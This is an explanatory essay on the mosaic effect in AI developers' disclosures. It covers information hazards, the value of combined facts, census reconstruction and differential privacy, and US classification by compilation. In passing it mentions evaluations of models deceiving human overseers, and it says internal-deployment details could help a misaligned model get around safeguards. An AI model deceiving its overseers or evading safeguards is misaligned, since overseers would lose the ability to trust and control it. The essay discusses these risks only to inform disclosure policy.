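# The mosaic effect in the disclosure of AI capability and safety information

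## The mosaic effect and the information AI developers disclose

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone. The idea comes from intelligence analysis, where an analyst might work out a foreign army's plans from shipping notices, local newspapers and holiday photographs, none of them secret. David Pozen, then a law student, examined it at length in a 2005 article whose abstract appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*. Pozen called it a basic precept of intelligence gathering that information nearly useless to its holder gains significance when combined with other information, because the combination shows how the pieces relate. A government that studies its adversaries this way has to assume that they study it the same way. *Sum of its Parts*, a WNYC Studios report on Pozen's work, explained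 that this is why such a government tries to keep even innocuous fragments to itself.

The official definition of the mosaic effect for US federal agencies appears in *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on publishing government data. It defines the effect as the risk that a collection of data, when combined with other available information, will compromise a protected interest such as privacy, national security or law enforcement. The memorandum replaced OMB's *M-13-13* (2013), whose definition put the identification of individuals first and mentioned security only in a parenthesis. Under the current rule, an agency must consider what other information is public, in any medium and from any source, before it releases potentially sensitive data.

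OMB's definition of the mosaic effect includes harm. It is cleaner to leave harm out, because historians and epidemiologists also work by combining scattered facts, and most of their findings are harmless.

Suppose a fictional AI company called Larch keeps its launch dates secret. Its public safety policy says that outside testers receive every new model exactly six weeks before launch. A small testing firm mentions on its blog that its staff started work on a new model from a returning client on 2 March. The firm's annual report shows that Larch is the only client it has ever had. Anyone who reads all three can work out that Larch plans to launch a model on 13 April. The reader needs the policy for the six-week interval, the blog post for the starting date, and the annual report for the client's name. Each statement had an ordinary reason to be public, and two different organisations made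 them, so quite possibly nobody at either one ever saw all three together.

### From the effect to the argument

Concluding from that story that the testing firm should have kept its client list private requires a further step, the mosaic argument, which is the inference from the mosaic effect to withholding an item that is harmless by itself. The civil-liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer separated the two in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010). He wrote that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world but becomes controversial when a government uses it to justify withholding information it would otherwise release, silencing people who would otherwise have a right to speak, or collecting what citizens would otherwise keep confidential. Pozen similarly thought the theory "essentially valid" but objected to how agencies had applied it in freedom of information cases, in ways that nobody could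 falsify and that invited overreach.

Accepting the mosaic effect also doesn't commit someone to any particular policy on secrecy, because the effect can support opposite conclusions. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* points out that if scattered government records are worth hiding because they can be combined, then the government's own mass collection of telephone records threatens privacy for the same reason.

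The main question the mosaic effect leaves open is the baseline, meaning what the feared recipient already knows or can learn by other routes. If a trade newspaper had already printed Larch's April date, hiding the client list would protect nothing. Under OMB's rule, agencies survey public data to catch a release that would complete a dangerous picture. The survey can also show that the picture is already complete, or that so many pieces are missing that one more makes no difference.

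The mosaic argument in its modest form concerns one item and one picture, as with the client list and the launch date. It can be extended to argue for blanket withholding, which means refusing to release a whole category of information without judging each item. On this reasoning, any item might complete some picture and no one can foresee which, so the safe course is to release none. The testing firm would then publish nothing about its work, including whatever it had learned about the safety of Larch's models.

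The mosaic effect is easy to confuse with several related ideas. Some facts are dangerous on their own, such as a working method for breaking into a hospital's computers, and the case for withholding them doesn't depend on what they could be combined with. Official confirmation of a rumour makes people surer of a fact already in circulation and freer to act on it openly, but it adds no new fact. In American constitutional law, "mosaic theory" is the idea that courts should judge a whole sequence of government surveillance together when they decide whether it amounts to a search. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) describes this theory and rejects it. In the securities business, a "mosaic" is an analyst's picture of a company. The SEC, the US securities regulator, lets a company help complete that picture with an immaterial detail, provided that the company does not break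 a material fact into immaterial-looking pieces.

### What frontier developers release

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, put out information in several forms:

- Compute figures, chiefly training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model.
- Benchmark scores, which are results on a fixed set of test tasks, such as the software engineering problems of SWE-Bench Pro.
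- Evaluation summaries, which condense the results of tests for worrying abilities or tendencies, for example skill at hacking or at deceiving a human overseer.
- System cards, the documents that accompany a model's release and describe its abilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards.
- Risk reports, in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose and on what evidence.
- Research papers, which set out methods and experiments, sometimes in enough detail for others to repeat them.
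- Prices, usually a charge per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends or receives.

Developers also disclose a good deal in passing remarks, which a patient reader can collect. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) quote several of these remarks, each a sentence or less, in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, their study of models that developers use for their own research. OpenAI mentioned that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. It also described its "mini" and "nano" models as smaller and faster variants of its flagship. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's own development and reported a fourfold productivity gain on average.

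Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose more about how they use models internally, including the share of internal computing that goes to in-house models, how long those models run without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These facts would let outsiders notice a jump in capability, or see that a model was helping to train its successor with little supervision. California's SB 53 obliges developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how developers use a model, but neither specifies which details about internal use should become public.

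Some evidence suggests that outside checking is scarce even for published work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The estimate is weak because it rests on ten papers and a single coder (the confidence interval runs up to 27.8%), but the result would be unlikely if such checks were routine. Withholding more information would make these checks even harder.

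### The two harms

In its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying a major model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise this information, "such as to protect intellectual property or safety". These are quite different concerns, since the first is about helping a competitor and the second is about helping someone cause physical or cyber harm. The passage doesn't explain how information becomes sensitive, either alone or in combination.

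Other writers make the same distinction. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to limit what a developer may redact from an outside evaluator's findings. In that summary, security-sensitive and commercially sensitive material are separate grounds for redaction, alongside legal privilege and third parties' confidential information. Navaie also treats information hazards and commercial confidentiality as distinct constraints on openness.

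The harms need separate treatment because they differ in who causes them and who bears them. When a competitor learns a trade secret, the loss falls mainly on the developer, whereas an attack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen harms the public. Competitors and attackers also start with different knowledge. A rival laboratory already knows how to train a frontier model and may lack only the developer's schedule or budget. A would-be attacker has little use for the schedule but may be missing some basic technique. A disclosure can therefore be very useful to one and useless to the other. Larch's launch date, for example, could help a rival time its own announcement, but it brings nobody closer to a weapon.

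Some information is sensitive for both commercial and security reasons. Charnock and colleagues note that details of how a developer uses and guards its internal models could reveal proprietary methods to competitors. The same details could also help adversaries get around the safeguards, or help a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) do so. An announcement that a developer had moved much of its computing power to in-house research would not fit neatly into either category. Rivals might feel compelled to speed up their own research, and the resulting race could endanger people who have no stake in any of the companies.

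Embarrassment belongs under neither heading. A developer that admits to running its models with little human oversight may attract regulators' attention, and Charnock and colleagues concede that public summaries cannot fully remove that worry. But that risk comes with being accountable. Amodei's proposed limits would not let a developer omit a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

### Information hazards

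The broader concept behind both harms is the information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, although that can also do damage. A hazard may come from one item or from several together, so the mosaic effect is one way an information hazard can arise.

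Bostrom sorted hazards first by the form in which information travels. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using a fission reaction to build a bomb may be enough for a capable team, which can work out the rest, and sometimes it is enough to learn that something is possible. An attention hazard can exist even when all the information is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible methods to consider, and pointing out the most potent ones shortens the search.

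Attention hazards make the baseline harder to judge. A published fact may go unnoticed among thousands of others, so drawing attention to it may still add risk. But secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom observed that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into pursuing it.

Bostrom also sorts information hazards by their effect. In an enemy hazard, information strengthens someone who threatens us. In a competitiveness hazard, it strengthens a rival, who may not wish us harm. An intellectual property hazard is a special case of this, in which another firm obtains a company's protected knowledge. The two harms of AI disclosure match these types fairly well. A recognition hazard arises when a public statement would stop people from ignoring something they all know, much like the confirmed rumour described above.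 A development hazard comes from progress in a field itself, regardless of who is competing. Bostrom came close to describing a mosaic here when he wrote that the makers of biological weapons would draw on virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry, fields in which most researchers do not aim to make weapons.

Such a broad concept is easy to overapply. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* suggests speaking only of a "potential" information hazard when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and warns against applying the label to something as broad as all biological research. Bostrom set out to catalogue the ways true information can cause harm, but did not estimate how common or serious they are. He thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, and that where the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to release more. He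 added that policies restricting information have often served special interests, which gives outsiders a reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

An AI developer therefore has to decide how to handle a compute figure or test result that is harmless alone but might reveal something damaging when combined with what someone already knows. The developer could withhold that item, the whole category it belongs to, or nothing, and the mosaic effect does not determine which is best.

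## When facts are worth more together: complements, substitutes and accumulation

Economists measure the value of a piece of information, V, by how much a person's expected payoff rises if they see it before choosing an action. Two facts A and B are complements when each is worth more to someone who already has the other, so that V(A and B) exceeds V(A) + V(B). They are substitutes when V(A and B) is less than that sum. The mosaic effect is complementarity among facts, where V represents how much a release helps the person the publisher is worried about. The three statements about Larch were complements for a rival because no two of them were enough to work out the launch date.

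Whether two facts are complements depends on what the user wants to do with them. If a safe opens only when both digits of its code are right, a thief gains little from one digit and a great deal from the pair, so the digits are complements. If the lock is faulty and opens when either digit is right, the second digit adds nothing to the first, so they are substitutes. *When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) uses a stricter definition, under which two signals are complements only if each makes the other more valuable in every possible decision. The paper tests for this by constructing two further signals from the original pair and checking whether one is at least as useful as the other to every decision-maker. By this test, the safe's digits are neither complements nor substitutes. The looser, user-by-user definition is more practical for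 disclosure, but it requires saying who the user is and what they are trying to do.

### Why the first piece can be worth nothing

A small amount of information can be worthless even to someone who would value a large amount highly. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that each action is best over a range of beliefs, so news that shifts a person's beliefs only slightly usually doesn't change what they do. For example, someone who carries an umbrella only when they think the chance of rain is above 50% gains nothing from a hint that raises their estimate from 20% to 25%.

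Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz turned this into a theorem in 1984. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate it for a person who can choose information of any quality from zero upwards. If the probability of each signal changes smoothly as quality rises from zero, and the person's best action changes continuously from a single starting choice, then the marginal value of information is zero at zero quality. Free information never makes such a person worse off, so if it is ever useful, its value must rise at an increasing rate over some range. This implies that people will not buy information in small quantities.

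Two exceptions to the theorem matter for disclosure. The first is a person torn between two actions, who can be tipped by a very small hint. The second is a source that rarely produces anything but settles the question when it does. Even raising the chance of a conclusive answer from zero to one in a thousand has some value, because that answer would remove all doubt. A document with a small chance of containing a complete method is therefore a different kind of risk from a document that certainly contains a small part of one.

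Much also depends on how one measures the quantity of information, as Radner and Stiglitz pointed out. Whitmeyer measures it by how far it is expected to move beliefs. If the user receives the most helpful information of a given quantity, even the first unit is worth something and returns never increase. But the first units are worth nothing, for almost any starting belief, if an adversary picks the least helpful information of the same quantity. So a publisher could nearly always release something that left its readers' decisions unchanged if it knew exactly what they believed and what they were deciding, though publishers rarely know this.

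### Sixteen boxes

Suppose a thief knows that one of sixteen safe-deposit boxes, stacked four by four, holds a diamond. Each box is equally likely to hold it. Four facts would locate the diamond: whether it is in the upper or lower half, the left or right half, an odd or even row, and an odd or even column. Each fact halves the number of boxes left. The diamond is worth 100, and opening any wrong box sets off an alarm and costs the thief 150.

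With two boxes left, the thief has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 150, so the thief stays at home. With one box left, the thief gains 100. The first three facts therefore add nothing to the thief's expected gain, and the fourth adds the full 100. This is true whatever order the facts arrive in, so none of the four is more dangerous than the others.

Changing the rules shows how much the result depends on the alarm. In the middle column below, the thief gets one guess, with no penalty for a wrong one. In the last column, there is also no limit on guesses, so the thief can open boxes until the diamond turns up.

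| Facts known | Boxes left | Expected gain, wrong box costs 150 | Expected gain, one free guess | Average boxes opened, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 6.25 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

With one penalty-free guess, every fact has some value and each is worth twice as much as the one before, so the facts are still complements. With unlimited tries, the first fact saves the thief four openings on average and the fourth saves only half an opening, so the facts become substitutes. Each fact carries one bit of information in every case, but the penalty for a wrong guess changes. When failed attempts carry little penalty and the attacker can repeat them, the early facts help most, and hiding the last one achieves little.

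Repeated measurements of a single quantity usually behave like substitutes too. Averaging n independent, equally noisy estimates reduces the variance to 1/n of that of a single estimate. The second estimate halves the variance, but the tenth only reduces it from a ninth to a tenth of the original. Outside estimates of a model's training compute partly fit this pattern. Even here, diminishing returns aren't guaranteed. Chade and Schlee construct a decision in which each further observation is worth more than the one before.

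### Differencing and reconstruction

Among real cases, researchers have measured accumulation most closely in statistical databases. The secret is a fixed list of records, and every published total is an equation about that list, so researchers can calculate what any set of totals reveals.

The simplest attack is differencing, which means subtracting one published total from another. Suppose a firm reports that its 50 employees earn £2.50 million a year between them, and a month later, after one resignation and no other changes, reports £2.44 million for 49. Anyone who knows who left also knows that they earned £60,000. Each total alone reveals very little about any one person. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured this effect using a model based on pay-gap surveys in Boston. They found that publishing an average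 salary removes under 5% of an attacker's uncertainty about one person's salary if the average includes at least five other people whom the attacker doesn't control, and 1% if it includes 24 such people. Publishing a second average, with half the participants replaced, removes only about 30% as much additional uncertainty as the first did. Two totals together can therefore reveal a salary exactly or reveal little more than one total alone, depending on how their memberships overlap.

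Differencing in this form needs exact totals, but Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that making every answer slightly wrong is not a sufficient defence. In their setting, as described in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), the database is a string of n zeros and ones, with one digit per person. The attacker can ask how many ones there are in any subset of people, and each answer is off by at most B.

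The attacker then eliminates candidate strings. If a candidate is wrong about a sizeable share of the people, its count on a random subset will typically differ from the true count by on the order of √n. If B is much smaller than √n, the attacker can soon rule that candidate out, and after enough random questions only strings close to the truth remain. For a database of 10,000 people, √n is 100, so errors of two or three per answer protect almost nobody against an attacker who can keep asking questions.

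### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tried a reconstruction of this sort on its own data. It had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, most of them for individual census blocks, which can have a single resident. To hide individuals, it had swapped some households' locations before tabulating and otherwise relied on aggregation. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues, most of them current or former bureau staff, worked backwards from 34 of the 180 sets of tables to individual records.

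One census block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table lists the resident's race as white, another lists a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he was not Hispanic. No single table gives all these details. For larger blocks, Abowd and colleagues treated each published count as an equation and used optimisation software to search for a set of individual records that satisfied all the equations.

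They then asked how much any two solutions for the same block could differ. When ages are grouped into 38 bands, 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, have only one solution. An attacker can establish this without seeing any confidential data. They also ran the calculation without two of the tables, which count people by race, one for everybody and one for adults. The number of people whose records had only one solution was then 82.9 million, so adding the two tables raised it by 14.3 million.

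Critics have disputed the significance of this result. Bureau researchers had earlier claimed that an attacker with a good outside file of names could reidentify 179 million people, 58% of the population. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that the published tables fit a practically infinite number of reconstructions, each attaching different identities to the records, and that the bureau had reported just one of them. The later calculation resolves this objection for the 97 million people in blocks with a single solution, but only partly for the other 211 million. Abowd and colleagues show that at most 20.1% of records nationwide could differ between an alternative solution and the bureau's file, but an attacker often couldn't tell which ones.

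Other critics argued that the attack did no better than guessing. If everyone on a block reports the same race, an attacker can guess a resident's race without a reconstruction. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, which covers a different attack, on machine learning models, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) state the general requirement that the attacker must learn something beyond what population statistics already suggest. Abowd and colleagues meet this requirement by looking at people whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common combination on their block, for whom the obvious guess is always wrong. They report that within the exactly reconstructed blocks, an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. The attacker would need to know each person's name, address, sex and age beforehand.

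The 179 million, 97 million and 3.4 million figures count different things. The smallest is the best guide to harm, because it counts people about whom an attacker would learn something new. Exposing that many people, about 1% of the population, is still a serious failure for an agency with a legal duty of confidentiality, but it is far from exposing most of the country.

### How differential privacy adds up losses

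For the 2020 census, the bureau adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics in measured amounts. A release has a privacy loss of ε (epsilon) if adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any possible result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. A small ε means the published figures would have looked much the same without that person's data.

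The losses add up across releases. If one release has a loss of ε₁ and a second, with fresh noise, has a loss of ε₂, then one person's data can change the probability of any pair of results by a factor of at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂, which equals e^(ε₁+ε₂). This composition rule holds whatever the attacker already knows, so the agency doesn't have to guess the baseline. It can set a total, subtract the loss of each release and stop when nothing is left. Addition gives an upper limit that often overstates the true loss, and *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026) is about computing the total more precisely for the 2020 census.

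The rule limits what an attacker can learn, but that information can still become useful all at once. Suppose a blackmailer thinks it equally likely that a politician is or isn't in a clinic's database, and will act only if at least 99% sure. The clinic publishes statistics several times, with a privacy loss of 1 each time. In the worst case, the odds rise to about 2.7 to 1 after the first release and 55 to 1 after the fourth. That is still only 98%, so the first four releases are of no use to the blackmailer on their own. The fifth has the same privacy loss, but it raises the odds to 148 to 1, which is just over 99%.

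The rule also covers only releases that carry noise, since an exact count has no finite ε. This limitation now matters in the United States, where the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise in June 2026 from everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. Under the order, coarsening (rounding or grouping figures) is the preferred method, and agencies may suppress figures only as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban extends to swapping and synthetic data, does not affect the published 2020 figures, and responds to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Those concerns predate the order, and in 2021 Alabama sued to keep differential privacy out of the data used for drawing voting districts, as the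 Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *data privacy concerns could mean less race and ethnicity data* (2026) recounts.

The ban makes it harder to publish detailed figures safely. Anyone can still subtract one grouped total from another, and without noise the agency has no cumulative limit on what its tables reveal together. It has to check the combinations itself or publish much less. John Abowd, the lead author of the reconstruction study, expects less to be published. He told NPR, for *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), that coarsening would drastically reduce the level of detail, and that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting data unusable. He has a stake in the method he helped to introduce, but his study compared the alternatives and found that suppression and heavier swapping either failed to protect people or damaged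 the redistricting figures too much.

### Judging a single release

The two race tables from 2010 left only one possible record for each of 14.3 million more people, but only when combined with 32 other tables and software that could solve the equations. Putting names to those records would have taken a further step. A reviewer who looked only at the two tables would have found nothing wrong with them. The risk of a release therefore also depends on what readers already have, what anyone publishes later, and methods that may not exist yet. A publisher can't withdraw an old fact when a new one makes it risky, which is one reason to keep a running record of releases.

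The same reasoning limits how often the mosaic effect should cause concern. Many collections of facts don't form a mosaic, because the facts may be unrelated, repeat each other, or add less and less. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in privacy law. They call a harm compositional when every step in a chain is lawful and necessary, but the result still breaks the rules under which the person first shared the information. In one of their examples, a friend mentions a confidence at dinner and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. They contrast this with cumulative harm, in which each step adds some visible risk and a reviewer could have objected to any of them.

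If every piece is necessary, withholding one is enough. A bank that hides whether the diamond is in an odd or even row can publish the other three facts, and the thief still won't attempt the theft, provided that the alarm works and nobody else reveals the missing fact. Strong complementarity therefore supports protecting a few well-chosen items, but does not by itself justify hiding all of them. Substitutes are harder to protect because someone who cannot get one will use another, so a publisher may have to withhold many to make any difference. But the reason to withhold substitutes is that each is useful alone, which is not a mosaic argument.

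### Where technical know-how differs

The census results depend on features that technical know-how lacks. The census is a finite list of people with a fixed set of attributes, and only one version of the list is correct. An attacker can write down every possible answer and strike out the ones that don't fit. Someone trying to build a weapon or break into a network has no such list. Several methods might work, some not yet invented, so facts that complement each other in one method can be useless to someone using another. That person can also run experiments to produce facts that nobody has published. Much practical skill is never written down, so a collection of documents can look complete and still not be enough.

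Technical disclosures also have no equivalent of ε. Differential privacy compares the data with and without one person, which is well defined because each person's record is a separate unit. It is much less clear what to remove to measure how much a paper on network intrusion contributes to the ability to intrude. Counting pages or bits doesn't measure this, and the sixteen boxes show that equal numbers of bits can have very different values. Expert judgement or an experiment with test subjects can give a rough estimate for a particular task and group of people, but the answer may change with a more skilled group or a better tool. Without an agreed unit, nobody can set a total limit for technical disclosures and subtract each publication from it.

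Adding noise is also a poor substitute for secrecy here. A census table remains useful when each count is off by a few people, because its users care about groups. But a published technique with random errors may not work, and a reader who can test it may be able to find and correct the errors.

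## Classification by compilation: secret collections of unclassified facts

US officials who guard military and technical secrets also have no equivalent of ε, so they judge combinations of facts under a written rule. The rule permits classification by compilation, or treating a collection as secret even though every item in it is unclassified. The rule is in section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009), in which President Barack Obama set out who may classify information and on what grounds. President Clinton's 1995 order had nearly the same wording.

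Obama's order was still in force in late 2026. That August, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises classification, described the order as the source of the classification rules. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Lauren Harper notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

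### The rule, element by element

Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items don't reveal. Suppose one navy office announces that the navy's only new long-range sonar will go to a certain warehouse in May. Another office publishes a notice mentioning that the warehouse will fit out only one ship that month, the fictional *Heron*. A planning officer then combines the two notices in a memo and concludes that the *Heron* will carry the sonar.

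The memo is a compilation because it combines existing unclassified items, and the additional relationship is the link between the sonar and the ship. The number of items doesn't matter, so a binder of two hundred notices about the *Heron*'s paint and catering wouldn't qualify if it revealed no new relationship.

The link must then meet the standards that the order applies to any secret:

- An official with the authority to classify has to make the decision.
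- The information has to belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control.
- It has to fall into one of eight categories, such as military operations or the capabilities of installations.
- The official must reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

The sonar link probably passes, because an enemy submarine captain who knew which ship had the longest-range sonar would avoid it. A link between the *Heron* and a carpet delivery would not pass.

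The last element requires that no single item already reveals the relationship. If the delivery notice had named the *Heron*, the navy would have published the secret itself, and the memo would add nothing. Even when every element is present, the rule permits classification but does not require it. Under another provision of the order, officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to do so.

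### Explaining the marking

An official who classifies something for the first time must attach a concise reason that cites at least one of the eight categories, unless the reason would itself reveal a secret. The official needn't write out the expected damage then, but *Classification standards*, the federal regulation that implements this part of the order, requires the official to be able to support the decision in writing if asked.

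Compilations need more explanation than other secrets because their markings look contradictory. Every paragraph may be marked unclassified while the cover is marked "Secret", and a reader might reasonably copy out the paragraphs one after another. Federal marking rules therefore require the document to explain when the parts are secret in combination and when they aren't.

Most people who mark documents never make an original classification decision. They follow a classification guide, which lists what is secret about a subject and at what level. In 2017, the last year for which figures exist, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, which apply an earlier decision to a new document, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The Defense Department's current manual for writing these guides is *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security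 Classification Guide* (2025), which replaced the guidance on this subject in an older manual, *DoD Information Security Program* (2012). Because so many decisions rely on these guides, a guide has to describe a secret combination of unclassified facts well enough for someone who did not write the guide to recognise it.

Some classification guides have failed to specify how many unclassified items make a compilation classified. Arvin Quist, the classification officer at the Oak Ridge K-25 site, a government nuclear facility in Tennessee, collected examples in the chapter *Classification of Compilations of Information* of his *Security Classification of Information* (1993). Under some guides for communications security equipment, a single inventory report was unclassified but a "substantially complete" list of a facility's equipment was secret. Quist asked whether that meant 75% of the items,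 or 99%. He also cited a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are secret, which leaves the status of 23 silos, or 499, unclear. Choosing the number is an original classification decision, which derivative classifiers have no authority to make.

### Quist's objection

Quist was writing under a 1982 order that had no separate clause on compilations. He thought officials should never classify a plain compilation, meaning one to which the compiler has added no information or expert judgement. He relied on what the Energy Department's classifiers call the keystone principle, under which nobody may divide secret information into parts that are all unclassified. If someone cuts up a secret photograph, at least one piece has to stay secret. On this view the navy should have held back one of its notices, because stamping the memo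 "Secret" leaves both notices public.

Quist applied the same reasoning to the Defense Department, which had sometimes classified lists of unclassified project titles because the lists revealed trends in secret research. He argued that if the trends deserve protection, the department should classify enough titles to hide the trends, because otherwise an adversary can collect the titles and find them.

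He also argued that releasing an unclassified item does no damage, by definition, so releasing any number of them does none, since a sum of zeros is zero. This fails for items that do more damage together than separately, such as the two digits of the safe's code, if officials judge each item in isolation. The argument works only if they judge each new item against everything already public, because the second digit then counts as damaging once the first has been released.

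Quist wanted classifiers to assume that whoever receives an item is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all the related unclassified information. Under that assumption, the navy would catch the problem when it reviewed the second notice. A compilation that seems to need classifying would then usually mean that someone had made an earlier mistake. Quist suspected that the Defense Department's practice of marking documents paragraph by paragraph encouraged such mistakes by isolating each paragraph from the paragraphs around it.

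The Defense Department's position was that a compilation of unclassified items should stay unclassified except in unusual circumstances where the combination provides an "added factor". The department's Coolidge Committee, made up of a former assistant secretary of defense and four retired senior officers, had been harsher in 1956, when it cited the classification of compiled unclassified data as an "attempt to do the impossible".

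The present rule is closer to Quist's view than this history suggests. Section 1.7(e) requires an association or relationship, and Quist accepted that an association could be secret, as when an ordinary component becomes sensitive once someone links it to a secret weapon. He also accepted that a compiler can add something secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance gave two examples: that a collection is complete for its purpose, and that it represents an official evaluation. There is a good case for keeping secret a weapons laboratory's list of the ten published papers it considers reliable, because outsiders can read all ten without learning that the laboratory chose them. The case for classifying the sonar memo is weak as long as both notices remain public.

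Secrecy might still give the navy some time if no adversary has connected the notices yet. Quist considered a rule of this kind, under which officials would classify a compilation if it took substantial effort to produce and an adversary would need about as much effort to reproduce it. He mentioned 15 person-years, a guideline from Manhattan Project declassification reviews, as a possible threshold. He rejected the rule, partly because gathering facts takes no scientific expertise and partly because most courts don't count the labour of compiling as grounds for copyright or trade secret protection. The legal comparison is weak because copyright and trade secret law is about who may profit from information, which has little bearing on whether a delay is worth having in a war.

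### Quantities and databases

Some combinations reveal a total rather than a link between facts. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission warned its classifiers that a single production or shipping record might cover too little material to matter, but that a large number of them would reveal the scale of a whole programme. Its remedy, which Quist quotes, was to classify enough of the records that nobody could collect a revealing number of those left unclassified.

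Designers of multilevel databases, which hold records at several levels of secrecy and show users only those they are cleared to see, call this the aggregation problem. They distinguish it from the inference problem, in which a user works out a hidden record from visible ones. For example, a clerk sees that a cargo plane can carry 20 tonnes and has 12 booked, but the system refuses to book another 5. The clerk can infer that the plane is carrying at least 3 tonnes of secret cargo.

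Neither problem has a fully satisfactory technical solution. A database can limit how many records each user retrieves, but two users can pool what they have. It can hide the plane's capacity from the clerk, but then the clerk can't do the job properly. It can display a false cargo entry to account for the missing space, but that puts false data into the system. Software can block only the combinations someone has listed, so a person has to identify the sensitive relationship first.

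### The Nth Country Experiment

The order does not specify who must be able to see the relationship. A collection of documents that is useless to a layman may be revealing to a specialist, and two episodes in the history of nuclear secrecy show how much depends on who assembles it.

Between 1964 and 1967 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out how easily another country could design a nuclear weapon. It hired three physicists, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, who had recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work. They could use only unclassified literature. When they wanted to run a test, they described it on paper and the laboratory's experts sent back an estimate of the result. After about three person-years of work over two and a half years, they had a design that the laboratory apparently judged credible.

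The public literature therefore contained enough for capable people to start from, but it did not contain a design. The physicists chose among approaches, noticed what the literature left out and calculated it themselves. In Quist's terms, they added substantive value, so their design was much more than a compilation. The laboratory classified what they wrote, which it could do without treating the textbooks they used as secret.

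The experiment measured what a small, skilled team could do with public information and some help. The three had advanced training and years of paid time, and the experts' replies spared them from running real experiments. They also knew from the start that such weapons worked, and they did not have to obtain the nuclear material or build anything, which are often the harder tasks. A less skilled team might have made no progress with the same books.

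The result also shows that the effort needed to assemble information is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. The design took three person-years, a fifth of the 15 that Quist mentioned as a possible threshold, yet few people would argue that it should therefore be published.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, was a freelancer with little scientific training. He had pieced together his account by reading the public literature, touring weapons plants and interviewing people in the industry, and government experts found it accurate enough to worry them.

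The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, whose category of "Restricted Data" covers information about weapon design and, as Quist notes, has no explicit requirement of government control. This mattered because Morland had written his article himself, and an executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The government also made a mosaic argument, that even information from public sources could be censored if someone compiled it and the result threatened grave and immediate harm.

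Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He found that the article included some important concepts that were not public, so he didn't rely on the mosaic argument alone. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that building a hydrogen bomb takes enormous resources, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster.

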